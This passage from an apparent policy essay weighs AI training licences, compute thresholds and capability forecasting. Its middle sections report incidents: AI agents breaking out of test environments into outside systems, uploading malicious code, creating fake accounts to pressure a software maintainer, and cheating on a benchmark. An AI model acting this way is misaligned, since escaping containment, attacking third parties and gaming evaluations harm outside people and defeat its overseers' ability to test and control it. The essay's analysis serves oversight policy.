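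The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the announcement of the Sanders–Casar bill with similar reasoning (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that AI's benefits in medicine, science and productivity are "already tangible", while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside the development of better models, and warns that an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the danger.

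The argument about China is a strong objection to a pause in one country, as supporters of the MIRI agreement would agree, but it does not apply to a worldwide block that China has joined and inspectors can verify. Castro's point about speculation is harder to settle. Nobody has shown that a training run will produce an AI that threatens humanity, but if the harm is irreversible, a regulator who waits for proof will be too late to prevent it.

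#### Small companies and large ones

Opponents of licensing often say it protects the companies it is supposed to control. The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, makes this argument about a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that would direct the Department of Energy to test AI systems and develop licensing requirements. The foundation accepts that established developers "may fare fine" with the costs but expects startups to do worse.

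A high compute threshold partly answers this objection. A company that cannot spend $140 million on chips will rarely train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, so S. 2938 would not affect most startups directly. The policy framework behind Anthropic's draft bill (Anthropic, 2026) would cover only developers that exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The objection remains serious for a new company that wants to compete at the frontier, because it would have to pay for compliance before its first large model earned any revenue.

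#### Harms that are hard to handle afterwards

Rules on use work best when many small harms come before a large one. Email filters improve because defenders learn from the millions of fraudulent messages that criminals send. Defenders get no such practice with a new disease that spreads before laboratories can make a vaccine.

Liability has a similar weakness. A company worth $500 billion could pay for a $10 billion accident, and that prospect should make it careful. But it could not pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Insurance and government inspection can partly correct this, but inspecting the developer already goes beyond regulating use.

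Computer crime law may also be hard to apply to AI agents. The main American statute punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems without being told to, prosecutors may be unable to find anyone who intended the break-in. The victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and courts have few precedents to guide them.

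### Telling governments about training without asking permission

Governments could learn about a training run without having the power to refuse it. In 2024, sixteen AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to assess risks before and during training and to share details with their home governments where appropriate. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what that could mean. Before a frontier run, a company would state:

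- when training would start and end, and how much computation it would use;
- what kinds of data it would train on, including any biological sequences;
- how capable it expected the model to be, and whether it might reach a danger threshold;
- where the computing cluster was, who owned it and how the company would protect it;
- how staff would watch for surprises during training, and who would test the result.

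Officials could check these statements against one another. Suppose a company reports a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that will occupy 100,000 H100s for 60 days. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster could do about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, twice the declared amount. The company might need the extra weeks for repairs or failed experiments, but officials would know to ask about the difference.

Advance notice would also give outsiders time to prepare. Evaluators could reserve staff for the week when training ended, and a national cyber agency could help protect the cluster from spies. Belfield thinks the burden would be small because companies already have the information they would report. Publishing all of it could help competitors or thieves, so the sensitive parts would go only to trusted bodies such as the home government.

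Requiring companies to give advance notice of a training run does little if a company honestly discloses a dangerous plan and the government has no power to object. Notice is most useful when combined with another power, such as the power to order an emergency stop or to check a model at release. It could also make prior approval more workable later, because officials could compare several years of company forecasts with the resulting models.

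### Harm before release

Critics of release checks and rules on use point out that a model can do damage before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though no customer had asked them to.

When Representative Erin Houchin and the other sponsors of the FRONTIER Act introduced it that month, she described an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. In a statement posted by Rep. Trahan's office, she argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". California's law might not have required the developer to report this one, because it treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition.

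Requiring approval before training would have prevented the Hugging Face breach if the authority had refused the training run. Reviewing the training plan alone would probably not have prevented it, because developers can test a model months after training starts and in a different computing environment. A secure test site with no usable route to the internet would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face, however capable they were.

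Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

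An official reviewing the training plans could not have seen a mistake made later in setting up a test. Checking the network connection immediately before each test would have prevented these four break-ins. Better training might also have helped, since a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence suggested that the target was real.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that during a test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but that no harm resulted. The institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's safeguards against cyberattacks off.

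This case is awkward for supporters of any approval requirement that depends on government testing, because the government's own test exposed outsiders to the model. The institute could have protected the public and still observed the model's behavior by using imitation websites and software projects inside a closed network. The attacks are also hard to explain as simple confusion, because their rate did not fall when the institute repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person.

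| Incident | Stage | Known damage | Would reviewing the training plan have prevented it? | Would a secure test have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Testing | Breach of an outside company | Only if the reviewer had refused the run or controlled later tests | Yes, if the agents had no route out |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Cybersecurity tests | Break-ins to outside systems; one malicious upload | Unlikely | Yes, by finding the connection first |
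| UK institute | Government test | None, according to the institute | Unlikely | Yes, by using imitation targets |

On this evidence, governments have a better case for regulating tests than for requiring approval of every training run. They could require developers and outside testers to inspect the network, monitor the model and report any contact with a real system. An approval rule could set the same conditions before training, but inspectors would still have to return when testing began.

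Supporters of a worldwide block can reasonably reply that these tests failed because of weaknesses people could have fixed, but a more capable model might find weaknesses that its testers could not. OpenAI's September incident, in which a model got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline, gives some reason for that fear. If containment cannot keep up with ability, the only safe decision may be not to train the model. The incidents of 2026 make this more plausible, but they do not show how close models are to exceeding what containment can handle.

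#### A gate before internal use

Some proposals would cover the period between training and release. In a letter of 16 September, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to require independent evaluations before a company deploys a model "both internally and externally". The Future of Life Institute signed the letter, although it also wants a prohibition on superintelligence. The requirement for internal deployment would let evaluators examine a finished model before its developer connected it to company systems or used it to help build its successor.

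Dario Amodei proposes a waiting period for the same stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wants the law to limit how fast AI can improve itself and to place independent evaluators inside companies with access similar to employees'.

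*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on improving the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days if the wait is required by law. Anthropic is also delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Even a leading opponent of a pause therefore now accepts some voluntary delay in training.

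A waiting period does not require anyone to approve the model. If the evaluators find nothing wrong, or fail to finish, the company can go ahead when the time runs out. The wait gives evaluators a chance to test a real model before it speeds up further research, but it protects the public only if somebody can extend it when the results are alarming.

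## Whether danger can be judged before a model is trained

Amodei's waiting period would begin once there was a finished model to test. A training licence has to come earlier, and many people who take the dangers of AI seriously reject licences for that reason. Their argument has three steps:

1. To approve or refuse a training run, an authority must judge how dangerous the finished model will be.
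2. The danger depends on what the model can do and how it behaves, and nobody knows either until the model exists.
3. The authority must therefore refuse every application, pass every application, or guess.

If they are right, regulators would have to refuse every training run, approve every one, or choose at random. Even the Center for AI Policy, which wanted permits, conceded much of the second step of their argument. But developers can predict a model's average performance well and a particular dangerous skill less well, and have almost no way to predict whether the model will tend to deceive people.

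### Average performance

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. Its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computation, so they can train several small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a large one. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the curve

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is the computation, *c* is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and *a* and *b* come from the small runs. (The exponent *b* is negative, so loss falls as *C* grows.) According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), runs about 10,000 times smaller were enough to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately. The company made the prediction shortly after training began but used no partial results, so an approver could have had it before the start.

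Loss does not measure what a model can do, so OpenAI also used training runs at least 1,000 times smaller to predict GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

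OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method works only if every small model solves a problem at least once in many attempts, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. The method is therefore least informative about tasks that small models cannot do at all, which are the tasks an approver would worry about most.

### Particular skills

A model's average performance can improve smoothly with size while individual skills change suddenly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day. In one of the paper's examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion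 got 80%. Testing only the smallest versions would have shown almost no sign of the skill.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists more than 20 examples and the amount of computation at which each appeared. One is the ability to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at this when it was shown a single example first, and its developers suspected that the model's design was to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the computation. An approver should therefore be cautious when a developer says that a model's design prevents it from acquiring a certain skill.

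In a 2023 paper quoted in *Emergence* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If success at one step does not affect the others, steady improvement at single steps produces a sudden rise in the final score:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
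|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A forecaster who measured success on single steps could predict the rise, which helps the case for prior approval. But the all-or-nothing score, which jumps, is the better measure of danger, because a cyberattack that needs ten steps fails if one goes wrong. The forecaster would also have to know in advance which steps the attack required.

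Some jumps remain when researchers use smoother measures, and a smoother measure can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this criticism of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model assigns, so lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always assigns 100% to the first option has an average score of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to every option scores 0.75, half as much, although both models do no better than chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps.

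*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives another reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. They depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers, as well as on how much it gives to the right one.

Performance often changes irregularly with scale, even on well-known tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, varied too much to fit a curve or showed no trend. Results also depended on the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, performance went up and down as scale increased in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which offered more answer choices and differed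 in other ways.

The 39% figure may be too pessimistic for a leading developer, which can run better experiments on larger models. Lourie and colleagues think better methods might overcome the difficulties. For now, an approver should ask a developer to show that its forecasting method works on its own models, because a curve from another laboratory may not apply to them.

Developers can make forecasting easier by changing less between models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports evidence that loss corresponds to capability when the pre-training data stay the same, even if the model's size or design changes. Developers can also test for a skill before it appears by itself. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), researchers gave small models extra training on tasks they could not yet do. The extra training makes a skill appear earlier, and the researchers used this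 effect to predict when larger models would succeed without it. In some cases, they could make predictions for models that used four times as much computation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes using simpler tasks as early indicators. It found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

### Dangerous skills at the frontier

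Most of these studies use ordinary test questions and fairly small models, whereas an approver would want to know about skills such as hacking in a model larger than any yet built. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) came closer to this problem in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six forecasting methods by fitting each to the older models in a set of 38 and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method had a typical error of about 8 percentage points and the worst about 20. Release date usually predicted scores better than training computation did, probably because it also reflects improvements in how models are built.

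They then forecast that in January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and 66% of those in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For agents with only simple tools, they expected 54% and 55% respectively. The software forecast was a little high, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% in November 2025. These forecasts are useful for predicting how good the best model will be at a given date, but an approver has to judge one company's training run, which might use unusual methods or data.

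METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, so a year of growth at these rates would bring the best model's horizon to about 19, 37 or 92 hours.

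Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had to choose between such trends in January 2026. Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. But Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered the January forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

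A straight trend can also mislead about how hard the next step will be. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Forecasting will become harder if AI keeps speeding up its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the speed-up that METR had estimated at Anthropic "very unexpected". In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in their group, gave a 50% chance that automated researchers would be better than a team of the world's best human researchers before 2029. By 10 November, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027.

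An approver would have some advantages over these forecasters. A training run may take only a month or two, so the approver would not have to predict as far ahead, and the developer could share private results from smaller models. But the most ambitious runs, which an approver has the most reason to worry about, are also the most likely to depart from past trends.

### Whether a model will deceive

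The forecasting methods above predict a model's skills, meaning what it can do. They don't predict its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes "truthfulness", but the test for it measures how well a model answers questions truthfully. A model could do well on that test and still lie when lying helped it reach a goal.

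Small models are a poor guide to the dispositions of larger ones because they may never face the relevant choice. For example, a model that cannot break out of a test environment is little evidence of whether a more capable one would. Post-training also shapes behaviour, and a developer applying to start pre-training may not yet have planned it in detail. Scher and colleagues point out that even after training, nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in situations unlike those it was trained on. OpenAI's September incident is an example, since the company had already penalised escapes in training.

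Rare behaviour is especially hard to find. If a model deceives its users once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the deception, yet the model would deceive people about 100 times in a million tasks. The objection to prior approval is strongest for rare behaviour, because an official cannot approve a training run on the grounds that the finished model will be honest.

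### How much testing a finished model reveals

A model's danger is often still unclear once the model exists, though the second step of the objection implies otherwise. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

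Results also depend on how much work evaluators put into the tools they give a model. Pimpale and colleagues got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with simple tools, while the best public system using the same model solved 62%. An evaluator with poor tools could therefore judge a model harmless even though a customer with better tools could make it dangerous.

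Experience has not solved these problems. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described an investigation with unusually good access to a developer. Much of the confidential evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not fully check the reasoning.

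Testing a finished model is still much better than forecasting what it will be able to do, because tests can reveal skills that nobody thought to predict. Ganguli and colleagues note that an ability may stay unknown until someone gives the model the right input. But officials who check models at release must also act on incomplete evidence, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to reject requiring approval before training.

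### The argument turned around

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. They would therefore "set conservative limits" on training, because a limit that is too high could lead to catastrophe. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests of general ability to revise the limit, tightening it when a new model matched an earlier one with less computation. They would also leave a large safety margin, since the tests are imprecise.

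One weakness of this reply is that if nobody could predict anything about an untrained model, no limit would be known to be safe, and 10²⁴ FLOP would be as arbitrary as 10²⁰. The MIRI team's limit is a little below the size of some models that people already use, which suggests that the team is making a modest forecast based on experience with similar models. People who would let every training run go ahead are making a forecast too, which is that the next model will be about as harmless as the last.

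Whether it is better to block or allow training runs by default depends on how common dangerous runs are and how much damage one could do. Not knowing which runs are dangerous is not by itself a reason for either default.

### What an imperfect forecast is worth

An approver can use a forecast that is often wrong if its error rates are known. Suppose that 1% of training runs would produce a dangerous model. A forecast flags 80% of those runs, but also flags 10% of the safe ones by mistake. Out of 10,000 runs, the results would be:

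| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe runs | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Share that is dangerous | 7.5% | 0.22% | 1% |

Most flagged runs are safe because safe runs are much more common overall. But a flagged run is about 33 times as likely to be dangerous as a cleared one.

Let *B* be the benefit of a safe run, *L* the loss from a dangerous one and *q* the probability that a particular run is dangerous. If refusing a run brings neither benefit nor loss, the authority should approve it only when the expected benefit, (1 − *q*)*B*, is greater than the expected loss, *qL*. That is the same as

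*q* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

| Loss from a dangerous run | Approve if *q* is below | Without a forecast | Flagged run | Cleared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5*B* | 16.7% | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 20*B* | 4.8% | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 1,000*B* | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If a safe run is worth $10 billion, the three losses are $50 billion, $200 billion and $10 trillion. With a $50 billion loss, the authority should approve every run and does not need forecasts. It should refuse every run if the loss is $10 trillion, because even a run forecast to be safe is too risky.

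The forecast changes decisions when the loss is between about 12 and 446 times the benefit. Without a forecast, the authority would approve every run if the loss were below 99 times the benefit and refuse every run if it were above that. So the forecast can help an authority stop a few runs when it would otherwise approve them all, or allow most runs when it would otherwise refuse them all.

A small improvement in forecasting can change whether any training runs should be approved. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, a forecast that catches 80% of dangerous runs is not good enough to justify approving any run, but one that catches 92%, with the same rate of false alarms, would justify approving the runs it clears.

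The answer also depends on the invented figure of 1% for the share of runs that are dangerous. If only one run in 10,000 were dangerous, a flagged run would have about a 0.08% chance of being dangerous, and the authority should approve it even if the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about how likely a run is to be dangerous and how large the loss would be.

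Someone who is unsure of the rate should use an average of the plausible values. A person who thought 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 equally likely would have to act as if the rate were about 1%, because the higher figure accounts for almost all of the average. This favours caution, but only if there is good evidence for taking the higher figure seriously, since otherwise anyone could block any technology by imagining a large enough disaster.

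The calculation assumes that a refusal is final and that it keeps the model from being trained. But a company could apply again with a safer plan, and a refusal would achieve little if someone else trained the same model.

### Approving a small step

An authority could assess a planned run by how far it goes beyond the last model that evaluators have tested, rather than by judging how dangerous the finished model will be, as the first step of the objection requires. If each new run could use at most three times as much computation as the last tested model, a developer would need five runs to get from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If evaluators needed 60 days between runs, testing would add about eight months.

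Increasing computation in smaller steps gives more warning of new abilities. GPT-3's accuracy at addition rose from 8% to 80% over a roughly thirteenfold increase in computation, and testing a model between the two sizes would probably have revealed the rise under way. But even a small step can bring a large change. Ganguli and colleagues describe a Google model that was about twice the size of its predecessor and wrote correct programs about twice as often, although earlier increases in size had brought very little improvement.

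A new method can also make a small increase in computation equivalent to a large one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. A run that combined three times the computation with an equally important invention would be equivalent to one with more than twenty times the computation. The rule would therefore have to limit changes in method as well as size. It would also have to limit changes in data, because the evidence that loss tracks capability is for cases where the data stay the same. MIRI's list of approved methods would provide some of these limits.

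The method works only if a model shows signs of danger at least one step before it becomes dangerous. Evaluators would have to refuse the next step while the current model was still safe, and the developer would object that it had done nothing wrong. Gradual improvement at the parts of a dangerous task could justify that refusal, but a disposition that appeared suddenly would give no warning.

### Checking again during training

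An authority could also approve only part of a run and require tests before the rest. During a 29-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, evaluators could test a saved copy about every three days. Leaving the chips idle for two days at each of nine tests would add about $86 million to the run's $140 million cost. Training could continue during the tests at no extra cost, but the model would have trained for two more days by the time the results arrived.

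These tests would be more useful with a forecast from the developer. If the developer had predicted a 20% score on a hacking test and the half-trained model had already reached 40%, the authority could treat the wrong forecast as a warning sign and pause the run without deciding exactly how dangerous the model was.

Evaluators would still need to give the unfinished model some extra training and good tools, or they might underestimate what it could do after post-training. Some skills might appear between tests, since researchers have seen sharp changes within single training runs.

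### Conditions an inspector can verify

The approval authority can set some conditions without predicting the model's abilities. Before training starts, an inspector can check that the site has no route to the internet, that the weights would be hard to steal, and that the stop command works. The authority can also require the company to book independent evaluators and agree in advance on which results would end the run.

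These precautions reduce the damage a dangerous model could do, so they can change the decision. In the worked example, a cleared run is too risky if the expected loss is 1,000 times the benefit, but the authority could approve it if good security reduced the loss to 400 times the benefit. However, a more capable model is also better at defeating security, so the precautions might fail in the cases where they matter most.

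The authority could also require every applicant to register its forecasts before training and compare them with the finished model. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to do this and hoped the practice would become common. After a few years, the authority would know how accurately each company predicted skills such as hacking. It would take much longer to learn how often forecasts identified dangerous runs, because if there were 50 frontier runs a year and 1% were dangerous, the authority would see only about one every two years.

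## Whether computing power picks out the dangerous runs

An authority that collects forecasts still has to decide which developers must submit one. Most proposals would base this on the amount of computation in the planned run.

### Why most proposals count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using computing power as the trigger for approval. The developer knows in advance how much computation a run will use, and a cloud provider can confirm the amount later without seeing the code or data. The rule is also hard to evade because, with the same design and methods, less computation produces a weaker model. Cost rises with computation, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million in chip rental, more than most universities and start-ups can spend on one model.

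*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that courts could treat the size of a run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm.

Both works recommend computation only as a first filter. Heim and Koessler trace three inexact links: from computation to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.8, and computation and risk were connected only through these links, their correlation would be about 0.5. Heim and Koessler conclude that such a crude measure should mainly trigger notice and testing, and that any precautions it triggers should be easy to lift later.

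Their reasoning counts against a ban on training runs above a fixed size, because such a ban makes computation the final test. It fits an approval rule better, because the threshold only determines who must apply, and the authority then examines the plan. A mistake still burdens a harmless developer more than it would under a notice rule, because the developer has to wait for an answer instead of just filling in a form.

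### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve. Estimates of this algorithmic progress, which includes better training data, vary widely. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ in *t* years.

A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others put *g* at about 3 for 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It measured how much capability rose with computation within three families of Llama models, then calculated how much leading models had improved beyond what computation could explain. Its central estimate was 6, with a range from 1, which means no progress,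 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that had reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from post-training. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, gave a best guess of 10 for the yearly factor and an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50.

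| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁵ does now |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

The EU adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in June 2024. A capability that required that much computation at the time would require about 6 × 10²³ FLOP two and a half years later at the threefold rate, and 3 × 10²² at the tenfold rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continues, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on computation would then do almost nothing to prevent such training.

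The decay may be slower for small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an example Epoch AI gives from its experiments, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer had the same effect as using 6.3 times as much computation in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper attributes most progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes of this kind, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

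If that is right, much of the measured progress came from training larger models, and a worldwide cap on the size of runs would make its own threshold go out of date more slowly. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training computation, and it thinks better data is probably the reason.

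Researchers could still discover new methods under a ceiling on computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. But Barnett counts every innovation equally. If a few produce most of the gains, the effect of a ceiling depends on whether researchers could have found those few without large experiments.

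### Capability added after the first run

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training computation. When they wrote, fine-tuning a model usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training it, and developers often fine-tuned the same model many times. But they also cited estimates that post-training improvements could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that by July 2025 industry observers put post-training at 10–20% of total computation and expected its share to grow.

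Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that almost every major AI rule rested on an outdated belief that larger pre-training runs would remain the main source of progress. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and some researchers thought good training data was running out. Companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Caputo thought this would weaken the EU's threshold in particular. Legally, crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption, but a regulator with few staff would probably treat it as the real cut-off.

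Developers have not given up large pre-training runs, and Anthropic plans to start one in January. But Caputo was right that a rule which counts only pre-training would miss an important source of capability. Proposals differ in how much else they count:

| Rule | Post-training | Computation spent on answering |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Not counted | Not counted |
| EU AI Act | Added to the total, along with the generation of training data | No threshold |
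| SB 1047, vetoed in California | Fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP created a new covered model | No threshold |
| MIRI draft agreement | Separate ban above 10²³ FLOP | No threshold, but larger clusters come under monitoring |
| Aguirre | Includes the training of earlier models that supplied data | Ban on running an AI faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Developers can count the computing power used in post-training once it is over. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the EU's guidelines and counts each stage of reinforcement learning. It also counts the 32 chips that ran a separate model to score the answers at each stage.

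Counting in advance is harder because a developer may extend training later. Suppose it plans a pre-training run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then decides to add 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total would pass 10²⁵ halfway through post-training. The authority would have to review every pre-training run that might later cross the threshold, or make the developer stop and apply before continuing. A separate threshold for post-training, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids this problem.

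Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions a legal definition would have to settle. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the repeated work counts. A model might keep learning after release, so its training would never end. Or a large model that needed approval might discover a more efficient design, which the company could use to train a powerful model below the threshold.

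#### More computation for each answer

A model can also do better when it uses more computation to answer a question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts.

Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer on each try, and the tries are independent, it has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once in 60 tries. An official who approves the training run cannot know how many tries a future user will pay for. The number of agents also mattered in the OpenAI incident, where more than 1,000 worked together. An official could not have worked out from the size of the original training run how many copies the company would run at once.

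Heavy use still needs a lot of hardware, so a limit like Aguirre's on how fast anyone may run an AI could cover part of this gap. It would have to apply to the companies and data centres that run the model as well as to its developer.

### Harmless runs caught and capable models missed

Leading developers often keep secret how much computing power they use in training, and Ansari notes that regulators rely on the figures companies report. The clearest examples of errors therefore come from models released between 2023 and 2025.

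GPT-4 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply to a developer that wanted to repeat that run today, even though people have used GPT-4 since 2023 without a catastrophe. It would not apply to a repeat of DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which is more than a year of frontier progress ahead of GPT-4 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

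OpenAI's o1-mini is another capable model that a threshold could miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047. Ho and colleagues rank it slightly above GPT-4.5, a much larger model, so a compute threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker one.

Specialised biological models can also easily fall below a general computing threshold. Heim and Koessler report that they generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models. President Biden's order therefore set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works, because data quality matters more for these tools and many research groups could reach a threshold that low.

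Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold. Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply that halving the computing power used in a training run sets a model back by about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier. A company facing a six-month review might prefer the smaller run.

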